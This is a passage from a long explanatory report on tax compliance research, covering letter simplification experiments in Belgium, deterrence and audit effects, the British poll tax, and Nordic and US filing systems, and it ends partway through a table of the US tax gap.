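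The tax bill experiment covered 1,216,317 people, the first round of payment reminders covered 229,751 late payers, and the filing reminders covered 148,925 late filers. The effects below are in percentage points, and the last two columns show the additional effect of adding each message to the simplified letter.

| Letter | What counted as compliance | Old letter | Simplification | Deterrence message | Moral appeal |
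|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill | Some payment by the 60-day deadline | 72.8% | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Payment reminder | Some payment within 14 days | 44.7% | +10.2 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Filing reminder | Return filed within 21 days | 31.7% | +2.6 | +2.8 | Not tested |

Simplifying the letters raised compliance every time, with the largest gains where the old letter was worst. The old payment reminder was long and technical, and it scattered the useful information among details that mattered only to the administration. The old tax bill already grouped the required steps together, which left little to improve. Using the person's name made no difference.

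Deterrence messages also worked every time. On the tax bill and the filing reminder, they added about as much as simplification had. Some of this effect may also come from clarity, since a person who learns the size of the penalty has learned part of the rule. A vaguer warning that the administration would regard non-payment as a deliberate choice had no significant effect, while naming the penalty and mentioning seizure did.

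The moral appeals had no effect on payment of the tax bill and slightly reduced payment after the reminder. The reduction was borderline statistically significant in the first year, but it appeared again and was a little larger when the administration repeated the experiment with 202,730 late payers. The letters in Minnesota and Junín had similar results. These findings may not hold in every country, because De Neve and colleagues also cite a British trial in which messages about social norms and public services sped up the payment of overdue tax.

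The fourth experiment helps to explain why the appeals failed. The administration showed online filers a pie chart of public spending, either before or after they completed their returns. Those who saw it before declared no more income than those who saw it after. In a survey of 79,334 filers, those who saw it before knew more about where the money went, agreed more with how the government spent it and valued public services more, but they were no more likely to agree that people should report their taxes honestly. Only about 5 per cent of filers answered the survey, so its results may not hold for the rest, but the declared incomes come from the administration's own records.

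### What happens when the bailiffs arrive

The effect of the simplified payment reminder shrank from 10.3 percentage points after two weeks to 6.9 after a month and 1.0 after six months. By then 84.5 per cent of those who received the old letter had also paid, because after 14 days the administration begins to pursue late payers with registered letters, seizure of wages and bailiffs. Simplification mostly changed when people paid and whether officials had to pursue them.

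De Neve and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without enforcement because the administration pursues debts above a certain amount more often than those below it. People who owe slightly more and slightly less than that amount differ only in the enforcement they face. Among those sent the old letter, the share who faced enforcement jumped by 14.6 percentage points at the threshold, and the share who had paid after 180 days rose by 6.1 points. So for every 100 extra people officials pursued, about 42 paid who otherwise would not have.

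Just below the threshold, officials pursued 21 per cent of the people with the old letter, and 81.3 per cent had paid. Without enforcement the figure would have been about

81.3 − 21 × 0.42 ≈ 72.5 per cent.

Among people with the simplified letter, officials needed to pursue only 13.2 per cent, and 85.7 per cent had paid. The same calculation gives about 80.2 per cent. The difference of 7.7 points is the estimated effect of the simpler letter on its own. This estimate assumes that enforcement works equally well on people whom officials pursue only above the threshold and on those they would pursue anyway. It also comes from a country where everyone knows that bailiffs exist, so it does not show how well a polite, clear letter would work without the threat of enforcement.

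By this estimate, raising an extra euro cost about 5 cents through simplified reminders and 31 cents through more enforcement. The reminders cost €79,550 to redesign and print, and they brought in or saved about €3.9 million.

Some of the benefit lasted into the following year, when late payers who had received the simplified reminder were 1.3 percentage points more likely to pay on time. The deterrence messages had no effect beyond the first year. People who were late twice responded as strongly to the second simplified letter as to the first. Simplification had the largest effect on parents, who may find it harder to keep track of deadlines, and on people whose payment records were neither very good nor very bad. It had little effect on people who pay readily or are very unlikely to pay at all. This pattern fits an explanation based on ability to comply better than one based on fear or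 respect.

The Belgian experiments leave a large part of the question open, however, because they simplified letters while the tax law stayed the same for everyone. Compliance meant filing or paying on time. The only experiment that measured how much income people declared tested the pie chart, not simplification. The Danish errors are wrong figures in returns, often about what counts as a deduction, and printing the deadline in bolder type would not correct them. Plainer rules on deductions could reasonably be expected to reduce such errors, but the evidence for simplifying the law is much weaker than the evidence for simplifying letters.

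### The price of complexity

Complexity also harms people who break no rules. US taxpayers can subtract a fixed standard deduction from their income or itemise, listing expenses such as charitable gifts one by one and keeping the paperwork. If itemising took no effort, everyone whose expenses exceeded the standard deduction would do it. Benzarti (2020), in *How Taxing Is Tax Filing?*, used tax returns to show that many of these people do not, and so give up large savings.

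Suppose the standard deduction is 12,000 and a nurse who pays tax at 22 per cent has 13,000 of deductible expenses, so itemising would save her 220. If she takes the standard deduction anyway, she must value the time and bother of itemising at 220 or more. Applying this reasoning to many taxpayers gave a monetary estimate of the burden of complexity that was well above earlier estimates from surveys. It also rose with income, as one would expect if the burden is mainly time and high earners' time is worth more. The method assumes that people know what they are giving up, because the data cannot distinguish a nurse who has never heard of itemising from one who considered it and decided against it.

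In *Some Taxpayers Forgo Benefits of Itemizing Due to Filing Costs* (2017), which summarised an earlier version of the work, the US National Bureau of Economic Research said the total cost of complying with the federal tax system may exceed 1 per cent of GDP. Most of that cost was the time people spent filling out schedules and collecting receipts.

Poorer households can lose money in the same way when they fail to claim a benefit. The Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the earnings of low-paid American workers, but some who are entitled to it never apply. De Neve and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bhargava and Manoli (2015) sent information about the credit to people who had not claimed it. A simpler mailing significantly increased the number who claimed. In another trial, reminders about the credit had no long-term effect but worked again when repeated, so a clear letter may need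 to go out every year.

Measures of compliance leave out these losses because the law permits people to overpay and to leave benefits unclaimed. But confusing instructions can lead some people to pay too little and others to pay too much, so an agency that counts only underpayment will underestimate the harm done by complicated rules.

### Does openness build trust?

Governments often also expect clear rules to increase trust, because people can see how officials reach decisions. In a thesis reviewing the research, Ripamonti found that survey studies frequently link transparency with higher trust but often measure both by asking the same people. Someone who likes the government may rate it as both open and trustworthy, whatever it publishes. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are more ambiguous.

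Wang and Guan (2023), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, pooled 49 studies and found that government openness had a small positive average effect on trust (0.13). The effect was weaker when the information reached people through a computer and when it concerned how officials made decisions. Automated government would depend on both kinds of openness.

Some of the clearest positive results come from the Netherlands. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, surveyed 1,546 people about the regulators of schools, health care and financial markets. Everyone read a short description of one regulator. Most also read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and punished it a year later. Some of these readers learned only what the regulator had decided, while others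 also learned how, why, or both.

Information about the decisions raised trust in the school and health regulators but not significantly in the financial one. Across the whole sample, differences in what people read explained about 2 per cent of the variation in trust. Explaining the reasons raised trust further only for the school regulator. People found its decision, to fine a school, the hardest of the three.

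Other experiments have found no effect or a negative one. In the United States, *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) tested whether just knowing that they could ask for official documents would make people trust government agencies more. Telling them about the Freedom of Information Act left their trust unchanged or slightly lower.

In *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust* (2013), Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues showed Dutch students government web pages about air pollution and South Korean students pages about identity theft. Korean students who read a full account of how officials had made a decision rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower, on a five-point scale, than those who had read nothing. Dutch students did not react to the equivalent account. The researchers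 expected a stronger negative reaction in Korea because people there accept larger differences in power and may be disappointed to see leaders struggle. But the groups were small and read about different problems at different levels of government, so culture is only one possible explanation.

Public support may depend more on what an agency's openness reveals than on the openness itself. In three survey experiments with 2,058 British people, *Transparency and citizen support for public agencies* (2024) found that transparency increased support for foreign aid, especially among people who were sceptical at first. SDG Communicator's *Navigating the transparency dilemma* (2025) describes a later experiment on a different British sample, which added one sentence to the description of the aid agency's openness, warning that this openness might expose corruption, fraud and mismanagement. The sentence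 lowered support by about 0.47 points on a ten-point scale, roughly as much as transparency had raised it.

People may not notice how open an authority is. In *Transparency actually*, the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who believed that a decision process was transparent thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But they based this belief largely on cues, such as an outside source's statement that the process was open, and much less on how open it really was. Actual transparency had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision. An authority could therefore win acceptance by claiming to be more open than it is, at least until someone checks the claim.

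Giving reasons seems a safer choice than opening every meeting. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht and colleagues report an experiment about new rules at a school. People were more willing to accept the process when they could see the reasoning behind the decision, and a careful explanation after a closed meeting worked about as well as full openness. Watching the whole process was better only when the participants argued respectfully and rationally, which officials can't always guarantee.

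All of these experiments measured opinions, and none tested whether people then obeyed a rule. Since legitimacy predicted compliance only weakly in the policing surveys, a small rise in trust is unlikely to visibly change what people pay. A stronger argument for publishing rules and reasons is that people can't follow a rule they haven't seen or challenge a decision whose basis they don't know.

### Clear rules are also clear to cheats

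When everyone can understand a rule, people can also see exactly how to get around it. Lawyers discuss this as a choice between rules, which settle the answer in advance, and standards, which leave it to be worked out afterwards. "Deduct 100 for each square metre of home office" is a rule, while "Deduct a reasonable share of your housing costs" is a standard. The photographer can apply the rule with a tape measure, but to apply the standard she must guess what an auditor would think reasonable or pay an adviser to guess.

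The legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to gather the information and settle the details beforehand. Standards cost more to use, both for people working out what to do and for officials judging their conduct later. If a rule costs K more to write and saves each user k in working out what to do, the savings exceed the extra cost once more than K/k people use it. For example, if a schedule of home-office rates cost 2 million more to produce than one vague sentence and saved each user 50 in advice, it would break even at 40,000 users. Most tax questions affect far more people than that. Kaplow adds that people who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to act on it, which supports clear rules where most violations are honest mistakes.

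A rule set in advance will fit some cases badly. It will apply to some people its makers did not have in mind and miss some they meant to include. For example, someone with a large spare room can call it an office and claim for every square metre, and the auditor may have no grounds to object.

Income thresholds offer the most obvious opportunity to work around a clear rule. Suppose a childcare grant of 2,000 goes only to people who declare income of up to 30,000. A house painter who earns 30,500 can gain the whole grant by leaving out one cash job of 500. Another might legally stay under the line by turning down work in December. If many people did either, tax records would show a cluster of incomes just below 30,000 and a gap just above it, which economists call bunching. An employee whose employer reports every payment would have much less room to do either. A standard, such as a grant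 for "families in need", would give the painters no figure to aim at, but it would also leave many eligible parents unsure whether to apply.

Another option is to make a rule harder to exploit by adding detail. Kaplow separates how detailed the law is from when its content is settled. If the grant shrank by 20 for every 100 earned between 25,000 and 35,000, hiding the 500 job would gain the painter 100 instead of 2,000. Parents would find it harder to work out their grant in their heads, but a program could do it for them, so software makes this kind of detail less of a burden.

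Another way to limit gaming is to publish what people owe but not how the agency decides when to pursue them. The Belgian enforcement threshold is precise, and officials follow it closely enough for the effect to show in the data. But De Neve and colleagues found no bunching of debts just below it, which they took to confirm that the public did not know where it was. If the administration had published the figure, some late payers would have had good reason to pay just enough to fall below it.

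## Does consistent enforcement raise compliance?

Belgium's secret threshold means officials do not treat all late payers alike. More consistent enforcement could raise compliance by making would-be evaders think they are more likely to get caught. It could also reassure honest people that others are paying too.

### Certainty and severity

The eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that a certain punishment deters better than a harsh one, and most criminologists still agree. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) reviews the modern evidence and finds that the perceived certainty of punishment deters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin argues more narrowly in *Deterrence* that the certainty of getting caught is what deters, whatever penalty follows. Friends, relatives and employers often react to the arrest itself, and their disapproval can hurt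 a person more than the sentence.

The evasion model gives another reason to favour raising the chance of detection over raising the penalty. The house painter who hides 1,000 at a 2 per cent chance of detection expects to gain 289.50. Doubling the penalty from 225 to 450 reduces this to 285. Doubling the chance of detection to 4 per cent reduces it to 279, because a painter who is caught pays the 300 of tax as well as the penalty. In theory, risk aversion could reverse the ranking, since cautious people dread a rare large loss more than a frequent small one.

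Studies of crime have found mixed effects from harsher sentences. When young people in Florida turn 18, they move from the juvenile courts to the much harsher adult courts, but Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at that birthday. Raphael and Ludwig found no effect from a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened armed offenders with longer federal sentences. Helland and Tabarrok did find an effect from California's "three strikes" law. They compared people who had two serious convictions, and so faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, with similar people who had narrowly avoided a second. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those facing the long sentence, though the extra imprisonment probably cost more than the crime it prevented would have.

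Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. But in a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail led many people with unpaid court-ordered fines to pay. Certainty therefore works only if something unpleasant follows. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) complain that researchers usually study certainty on its own, although every punishment also has some severity and speed. A harsher penalty might have little effect where officials rarely catch anyone and much more where they usually do.

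Even a greater likelihood of being caught has modest effects on compliance. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. For tax, *When the agency wants too much* (Lancee, Rossel and Kasper, 2023) cites a review which found that raising the audit probability by a tenth typically raises compliance by 2 to 4 per cent.

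### Even checks or targeted checks?

People eventually learn how likely they are to be caught. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised that the police still caught very few people. Offending then returned to its old level. Tyler also cites an estimate that the risk of punishment has little effect until people believe it is about 30 per cent.

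If consistency means spreading checks evenly, each business may face only a small chance of being checked. Suppose a tax agency can audit 30 of the 1,000 small businesses in a town. If it picks at random, each faces a 3 per cent chance of an audit. If it audits 30 of the 100 businesses that deal mostly in cash, those face a 30 per cent chance and the other 900 face none. The agency can still claim to treat like cases alike, provided cash businesses evade more tax. That claim fails if officials choose badly whom to check. Tyler criticises American police forces for stopping and searching large numbers of people who had no involvement in crime, and for watching minority neighbourhoods more closely than their crime rates justified. Racial disparities in tax audits raise the same objection. Speed cameras and similar automatic systems check everyone who passes, so officials do not have to choose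 whom to check.

Consistent enforcement may also influence people who would never cheat. Conditional cooperators are people who are willing to contribute as long as others do. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2024), in *Paying Your Fair Share*, tested for conditional cooperation in US property taxes by telling randomly chosen households the average tax rate that others paid. Households that came to believe others paid more thought the system was fairer and were less likely to appeal for a lower bill. For every extra dollar they believed the average household paid, they were willing to pay 43 cents more.

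This response is much stronger than the response to tax letters in Minnesota, Junín and Belgium that told people most others pay. That may be because households in this experiment learned how their own rate compared with other people's. But appealing is legal, so the experiment measured how readily people accept a tax bill, not whether they would evade it.

### What an audit does to the next return

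In the basic evasion model, taxpayers already know the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty, so they learn nothing from being audited. Real taxpayers know less, so an audit could persuade them that the tax agency is monitoring them, or show them how little evasion it can detect.

*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main kinds of audit in the United States. In the 1990s the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did over 80 per cent of its audits of individuals in person. By 2023 it did about 85 per cent by post. A postal or "correspondence" audit usually covers a narrow issue and costs the IRS about $564, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit.

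The researchers used the records of about 380,000 self-employed people. For the 2014 tax year, just over 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit and almost 14,000 had a correspondence audit. Because the IRS chooses whom to audit, simply comparing audited people with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers therefore gave more weight to unaudited people who resembled the audited ones on over 200 measures, including the IRS's own risk score, and compared how each group's reported tax changed over time.

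| Type of audit | Audit began before the next return | Audit began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Reported tax up 42% over two years | Reported tax up 21% |
| Correspondence | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year after the audit |

Face-to-face audits raised the tax people later reported, regardless of when they took place. Late correspondence audits brought in an extra $1,294 in the following year, more than twice the cost of the audit, but early ones slightly reduced what people reported. Audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 had very similar effects.

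Nobody has explained why early letters backfire. In a survey, most people who had been audited by letter said they had never been audited, and about 40 per cent of recipients do not reply. That might explain a weak effect, but it would apply equally to late letters, which work well. The issues raised in the letters do not explain the difference either. The fall in compliance came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and those earning more than about $70,000.

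An audit that finds nothing may also reduce compliance. Two studies, one of British tax records and one of American tax records, found that people cleared by auditors reported less income afterwards, perhaps because they concluded that the tax agency was bad at spotting evasion. A later analysis of an extended version of the British data used a different method and found no such fall.

### The bomb-crater effect

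Laboratory studies have often contradicted the field evidence. Participants in tax games tend to declare less in the round after an audit. This pattern is called the bomb-crater effect, after the mistaken belief that a second bomb will not land in the same crater. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) tested in Vienna whether people think this way and why laboratory and field results differ.

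Their 273 participants received an income in each round, chose how much to declare and paid 25 per cent tax on that amount. Anyone caught underdeclaring paid twice the tax they had evaded. Participants also estimated their chance of an audit in every round and earned money for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three rules for choosing whom to audit.

| Rule | Compliance after an audit | After correcting for people already at the limit |
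|---|---|---|
| Random, with a known 10% chance | −13.2 points | +7.3 points |
| Random, with an unknown chance between 5% and 15% | −2.8 points | +13.8 points |
| The 10% who declared least | +19.2 points | No significant change |

When audits were random and participants knew the odds, they thought their chance of an audit was 4.3 percentage points lower in the round after an audit, although the researchers reminded them every time that it was 10 per cent. This was the first direct evidence of the bomb-crater belief. When the chance was unknown, an audit also gave participants some reason to think it was high, and their estimates fell by only half as much. When the rule targeted the lowest declarations, participants could learn that they had declared less than others and that declaring more would protect them.

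The last column accounts for limits on how much declarations can change. Someone who declared everything before an audit can't declare more afterwards, and someone who declared nothing and escaped an audit can't declare less. Laboratory participants often choose all or nothing, so including these cases makes audits look worse for compliance than they are. Excluding them turned the fall of 13.2 points into a rise of 7.3 points.

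Kasper and Rablen conclude that audits in the field usually raise compliance because agencies aim them at likely evaders, who can learn from them and improve. The 19-point rise under their targeted rule probably overstates the effect of audits, because participants who declare unusually little in one round are likely to declare more in the next even without an audit.

The bomb-crater pattern appeared again in a 45-round experiment by Fedeli, Bloise and Costarelli, published in June 2026 as *Tax policy levers and taxpayer decision-making*. Participants complied less after an audit, but the researchers did not ask them what they believed, so the results do not show whether the crater belief was the cause.

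### When the auditor is wrong

Audits can also wrongly find evasion. Lancee and colleagues tested how such errors affect compliance in a preregistered online experiment with 501 people, representative of the British population. Participants played 18 rounds of a game much like the one in Vienna, with a 25 per cent tax, a fine of twice the evaded tax and a 40 per cent chance of an audit.

In some rounds, participants knew that if the agency audited them, it might overestimate their income. The chance of this was either 10 or 50 per cent, and the overestimate was either a tenth or a half of their income. A participant who earned and declared 25,000 would normally pay 6,250 in tax. If the agency overestimated that income by half, it would count 12,500 as hidden and fine the participant another 6,250.

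The threat of unfair audits raised compliance slightly. Participants declared about 76 per cent of their income when audits were always accurate and about 3 percentage points more when audits could be mistaken. Raising the chance of a mistake from 10 to 50 per cent added only another 1.6 points, and the size of the mistake made no difference.

Experiencing a mistake, however, lowered compliance. Compliance in the next round fell by about 1.5 points more after an accurate audit than after no audit, and by 6.5 points more after an overestimate. Asked to explain this kind of reaction, one participant described holding back income "purely as a fine for incompetence".

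Lancee and colleagues also report much larger falls, of up to 30 points, when they compare people fined after an accurate audit with people fined the same amount after a large overestimate. These figures are hard to interpret because, for the fines to match, the person whose income the agency overestimated by half must have declared far more to begin with, and so had further to fall.

People's reactions to audits depended on how compliant they usually were. The most compliant third, who on average declared 97 per cent of their income and mostly said they wanted to be honest or to contribute, hardly reacted to any audit, fair or unfair. The middle third, who mostly wanted to avoid fines, reacted most. Their compliance fell by 6 points after an accurate audit and 9 after an overestimate, but the difference between these falls could be due to chance.

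The average bonus was only 54 pence, and participants could not appeal. Real taxpayers could lose far more money but could also get a mistake corrected. Still, the experiment suggests that an agency could gain a little by making people fear its mistakes and lose some of that gain each time it made one.

### The British poll tax

A large natural test of how unfairness affects compliance began in 1990, when Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax in England and Wales with a poll tax. Every adult in a council area owed the same amount, whatever their income or the value of their home. Few people were exempt, though students and the unemployed paid a fifth. Many people thought the tax was unfair and refused to pay. The government abolished it in 1993 and returned to a tax based on property values.

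Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, measured evasion in 346 councils from 1980 to 2009 as the share of the tax due that each council failed to collect. Evasion averaged just under 3 per cent before the poll tax and between 10 and 15 per cent during it. It was still 6.3 per cent in the first two years of the tax that replaced it.

The researchers then split the councils into those where evasion had risen more than expected from their income, population, politics and other characteristics, and those where it had risen less. The two groups had looked alike throughout the 1980s. After the poll tax was abolished, the councils where evasion had risen more than expected had significantly more evasion every year until 2002, although everyone now lived under the new tax. The total loss was about £5 billion in 2009 prices, half of it after abolition.

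Besley and colleagues explain the slow recovery by reputation. Where nearly everyone pays, a person known to evade looks dishonest. Where many people evade, being one of them carries less shame, so high evasion one year encourages evasion the next. In a simplified form of their model, the share of evaders t years after a shock is

n + s × k^t,

where n is the normal share, s is the initial jump and k, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly last year's evasion influences this year's. Suppose n is 3 per cent, s is 10 points and k is 0.7. Evasion is 13 per cent at the peak, 10 per cent a year later, 4.7 per cent after five years and 3.3 per cent after ten. If reputation did not matter, k would be 0 and evasion would return to 3 per cent as soon as the unfair tax ended. The same model implies that weaker enforcement raises evasion by more than its direct effect, because each new evader makes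 evasion a little less shameful.

Neither party control nor poor administration seems to explain the lasting difference in evasion. Labour councils may have been reluctant to enforce a Conservative policy, and they did have more evasion during the poll tax, but allowing for this did not remove the difference. If some councils were just bad at collecting tax, the two groups should have shown a similar pattern in the business taxes they also collected, but they did not.

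These checks do not establish people's motives. Residents of high-evasion councils may have lost their fear of enforcement, rather than their sense of shame, after learning that a council can't take everyone to court. Some people probably also didn't pay because they could not afford the bill. But whether people lost their fear or their shame, a temporary tax that they saw as unfair damaged compliance with its replacement for about ten years.

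### Equal treatment that feels unequal

The poll tax was about as uniform as a tax can be, but it provoked mass refusal. People seem to want officials to treat similar cases the same way, and many did not see rich and poor households as similar.

A rule can also be so crude that it treats similar cases differently. The Brazilian city of Manaus calculates property tax with a formula that sets a separate land price for each of 63 sectors. Two identical houses on the same street can have different bills if a sector boundary runs down the middle. The city fines every household that has not paid by 1 January of the following year, and officials have no discretion over whom to fine.

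Best, Caloi and colleagues (2025), in *Greener on the Other Side*, found that compliance was 8 per cent lower on the side of a boundary with the higher land price. Bills there were also 13 per cent higher on average, so some people may have failed to pay because of the cost rather than the unfairness. To separate the two, the researchers compared properties with similar bills but different gaps between their bill and what they would owe across the street. They also used a 2011 reform that changed the land prices but not the boundaries. About half of the drop in compliance came from the inequity itself, or roughly 40 per cent in a later version of the paper. The inequity reduced payment on the expensive side but did not increase it on the cheap side. Selective enforcement cannot explain the difference, since fines were automatic on both sides.

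In a survey that accompanied their property-tax experiment, Nathan and colleagues found that people were more willing to tolerate others paying lower rates when they learned that the lower rates came from exemptions, such as those for disability or old age. This suggests that an agency can make exceptions without losing support if it explains them.

Some people resent unfairness without acting on it. For *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (2025), Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner told US households how often the richest 1 per cent appealed against their property-tax bills. This made people think the system was less fair but did not change whether they appealed. Learning how often comparable households appealed also had no effect on whether they appealed, but learning how much money an appeal might save did. Perhaps people react more when others pay a lower rate than when others use a legal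 procedure open to everyone.

Strict enforcement is unfair in its own way when most rule-breakers have made honest mistakes. If the Danish agency fined every self-employed person with an incorrect income-tax return, it would punish about six people with simple errors for each person with gross errors. The photographer who misread the rule on home studios would get the same treatment as a painter who hid half his income.

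Tyler notes that threats can weaken people's own reasons for obeying, but suggests that authorities may avoid this if they enforce rules through fair procedures. He cites the three-city policing trial as one example, but it is weak support because residents' ratings of police legitimacy barely changed.

Letting officials decide whom to forgive could spare the photographer, but it would also let them favour people they like. An agency could instead write the leniency into the rule, for example by waiving the fine for anyone's first simple error. Everyone would get the same second chance, and the reason for it would be public. Somebody would still have to decide which errors were simple, which the Danish auditors can only infer from the figures.

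## How do Nordic and US tax systems differ, and how much tax goes unpaid?

Auditors who judge taxpayers from figures depend on how much data they have. In Sweden and Denmark, the tax agency already knows most of an employee's income and fills in the return. The US Internal Revenue Service receives much of the same information but asks the employee to report it again. In all three countries, self-employed people report most of their income themselves.

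### A nurse's tax year

A Swedish hospital takes tax out of a nurse's pay every month and reports the pay and the tax to the Swedish Tax Agency, Skatteverket. Banks report her interest and dividends. In spring, Skatteverket sends her a return pre-filled from these reports, which she checks and approves on her phone. Sweden taxes spouses separately on their earnings, so her husband's pay doesn't affect the tax on hers.

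Her main decision is whether to claim a deduction. She can usually deduct the cost of driving to work only if the car saves her at least two hours a day compared with public transport. Skatteverket does not know how she travelled, so she has to enter the figure herself. If she claims for driving 30 kilometres each way on 200 days but took the bus on 80 of them, she deducts 12,000 kronor too much, at 25 kronor for every ten kilometres. This saves her about 3,800 kronor in tax.

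Even Swedish employees whose returns are nearly automatic often make mistakes in the one part they report themselves. Skatteverket's *Skattefelsrapport 2025* (2026) describes random checks of commuting claims for 2021 and 2022, which found that about 60 per cent of the tax saved was claimed incorrectly. A second series of random checks, from 2021 to 2024, put the share at between 41 and 53 per cent.

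A Danish nurse has even less to do. The tax agency calculates her tax and publishes the result online in March, and that result stands unless she corrects it.

An American nurse also has tax withheld from her pay, and in January her hospital sends her and the government a statement of the year's pay and tax. By mid-April she must copy those figures onto a tax return, usually with commercial software or a paid preparer. She chooses between the standard deduction and itemising, works out which tax credits she can claim and, if she is married, decides whether to file jointly with her husband. In most states she also files a state income tax return. The IRS later compares her figures with the hospital's, so she gains little from misreporting them.

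Lenders report mortgage interest to the tax agency in both Sweden and the United States. Sweden's agency, Skatteverket, enters the deduction on a nurse's return for her, but an American nurse has to find the figure herself, and the deduction saves her money only if she itemises.

### A house painter's tax year

A self-employed Swedish painter estimates his profit for the year and pays tax on the estimate in monthly instalments. Unless his sales are very small, he also charges VAT and files separate VAT returns. His income-tax return arrives in spring with his bank interest filled in but the business section empty. He enters his sales and costs from his own books and decides, for example, how much he used his van for private trips. He then pays income tax on the profit, plus the social contributions that an employer would pay for an employee.

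Skatteverket, the Swedish tax agency, learns about some house painters' jobs through a tax reduction that covers part of the labour cost of home repairs. The painter takes the reduction off the customer's bill and claims the money from Skatteverket. Customers need an invoice to get the reduction, though some may prefer a lower price in cash.

A self-employed American painter pays estimated tax four times a year. A property company that pays him more than a set amount must report the payment to the IRS, but a family that hires him to paint its kitchen does not have to. The US has no VAT. On his annual return he lists his sales and costs, calculates a separate self-employment tax for Social Security and Medicare (the federal pension and health insurance schemes), and may deduct up to a fifth of his profit under another set of rules. He must also make all the choices the nurse did.

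| | Nurse, Sweden | Nurse, US | Painter, Sweden | Painter, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports the income | Employer, monthly | Employer, after the year ends | Mostly the painter | Mostly the painter |
| Who pays during the year | Employer | Employer | Painter, monthly | Painter, four times a year |
| Who completes the return | Agency; nurse approves | Nurse | Agency, except the business section | Painter |
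| Main decisions | Whether to claim deductions | Filing status, type of deduction, credits | Private or business cost; VAT | Private or business cost, plus the nurse's choices |

The two painters, unlike the two nurses, have similar problems, because pre-filling tax returns makes a large difference to people whose income comes from an employer or a bank but only a small one to people who send their own invoices.

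### What the countries tax

The Nordic systems also collect more tax as a share of GDP. Danish taxes came to 43.4 per cent of GDP in 2023, the second-highest share in the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025). In the United States, federal, state and local taxes come to about a quarter of GDP. Denmark raises 9.1 per cent of GDP from VAT alone. The nearest American equivalent is the sales tax, which states and cities collect and which is not in the federal figures on unpaid tax.

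Danish VAT has had a single rate since 1992 and covers nearly all goods and services, so shopkeepers rarely have to work out which rate applies. Danish returns for every type of tax have been almost entirely electronic since 2018. The system still has 122 special reliefs, with more than half of their value in personal income tax. But an agency can apply a relief automatically if it already has the facts, whereas American taxpayers usually have to know that a relief exists.

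### The IRS since 2025

In 2024 and 2025, the IRS moved closer to the Nordic approach with Direct File, a free online tool that let people with simple finances file federal returns directly with the agency. It was available in 12 states in 2024 and 25 in 2025, when it could import some of the data the IRS already held. Close to 300,000 people used it in 2025, while the IRS received more than 150 million returns. In November 2025 the IRS told the participating states that it would not offer the tool in 2026.

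The IRS created Direct File while the agency was expanding. Brookings' *The Internal Revenue Service (IRS)*, a podcast episode from November 2026, discusses it together with the agency's progress on enforcement and service under the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that gave the IRS tens of billions of dollars over ten years. The agency has since shrunk quickly. The *Snapshot Report* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) counts 31,273 employees who left between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30 per cent of the workforce. The IRS hired about 2,000 people in the same period, so its workforce fell by 28 per cent overall.

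About a third of the revenue agents, who audit individuals and businesses, left. So did 11,330 people in the division that helps taxpayers. To cover the 2026 filing season, the IRS moved 1,173 employees from other divisions, most of them to answer the phones. More than half were from senior grades. The technology department lost 29 per cent of its staff, and the IRS reassigned many of the rest elsewhere.

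Hiring in 2026 has not reversed the cuts. In October, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people during the year but that its headcount had barely changed. In November, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) described staffing as in line with historical levels, but added that the agency had lost many experienced people in rapid cuts. The IRS has managed with similar numbers before, but a new auditor can't immediately replace one who has spent twenty years learning how partnerships hide income.

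Brookings' *The IRS Spotlight* reported in September 2026 that the post of IRS commissioner had been empty since 6 March, for the first time since it was created in 1862. A chief executive, Frank Bisignano, runs the agency. Callers took an average of 14 minutes to reach someone in the 2026 filing season, up from eight. Enforcement revenue fell by nearly $5 billion between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, which Brookings attributes largely to staff losses. Audit revenue alone fell by $3.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

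Those sums are small compared with the total tax that Americans fail to pay. The larger risk is that taxpayers will start to report less tax. Face-to-face audits raised the tax that self-employed Americans reported in later years, so losing a third of the people who do them could reduce revenue for some time, though nobody can yet measure whether it has.

### How much tax Americans don't pay

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people legally owe and the tax an agency assesses or receives. The IRS defines its gross tax gap as the tax that people don't pay voluntarily and on time. In its latest projections, the IRS (2024) put this gap at $696 billion for tax year 2022, which means people paid about 85 per cent of their tax voluntarily and on time.

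| US federal tax gap, tax year 2022 | Billion dollars | Share of gross gap |
|---|---|---|
| Understated on returns filed on time | 539 | 77% |
| Reported on time but not paid on time | 94 | 14% |
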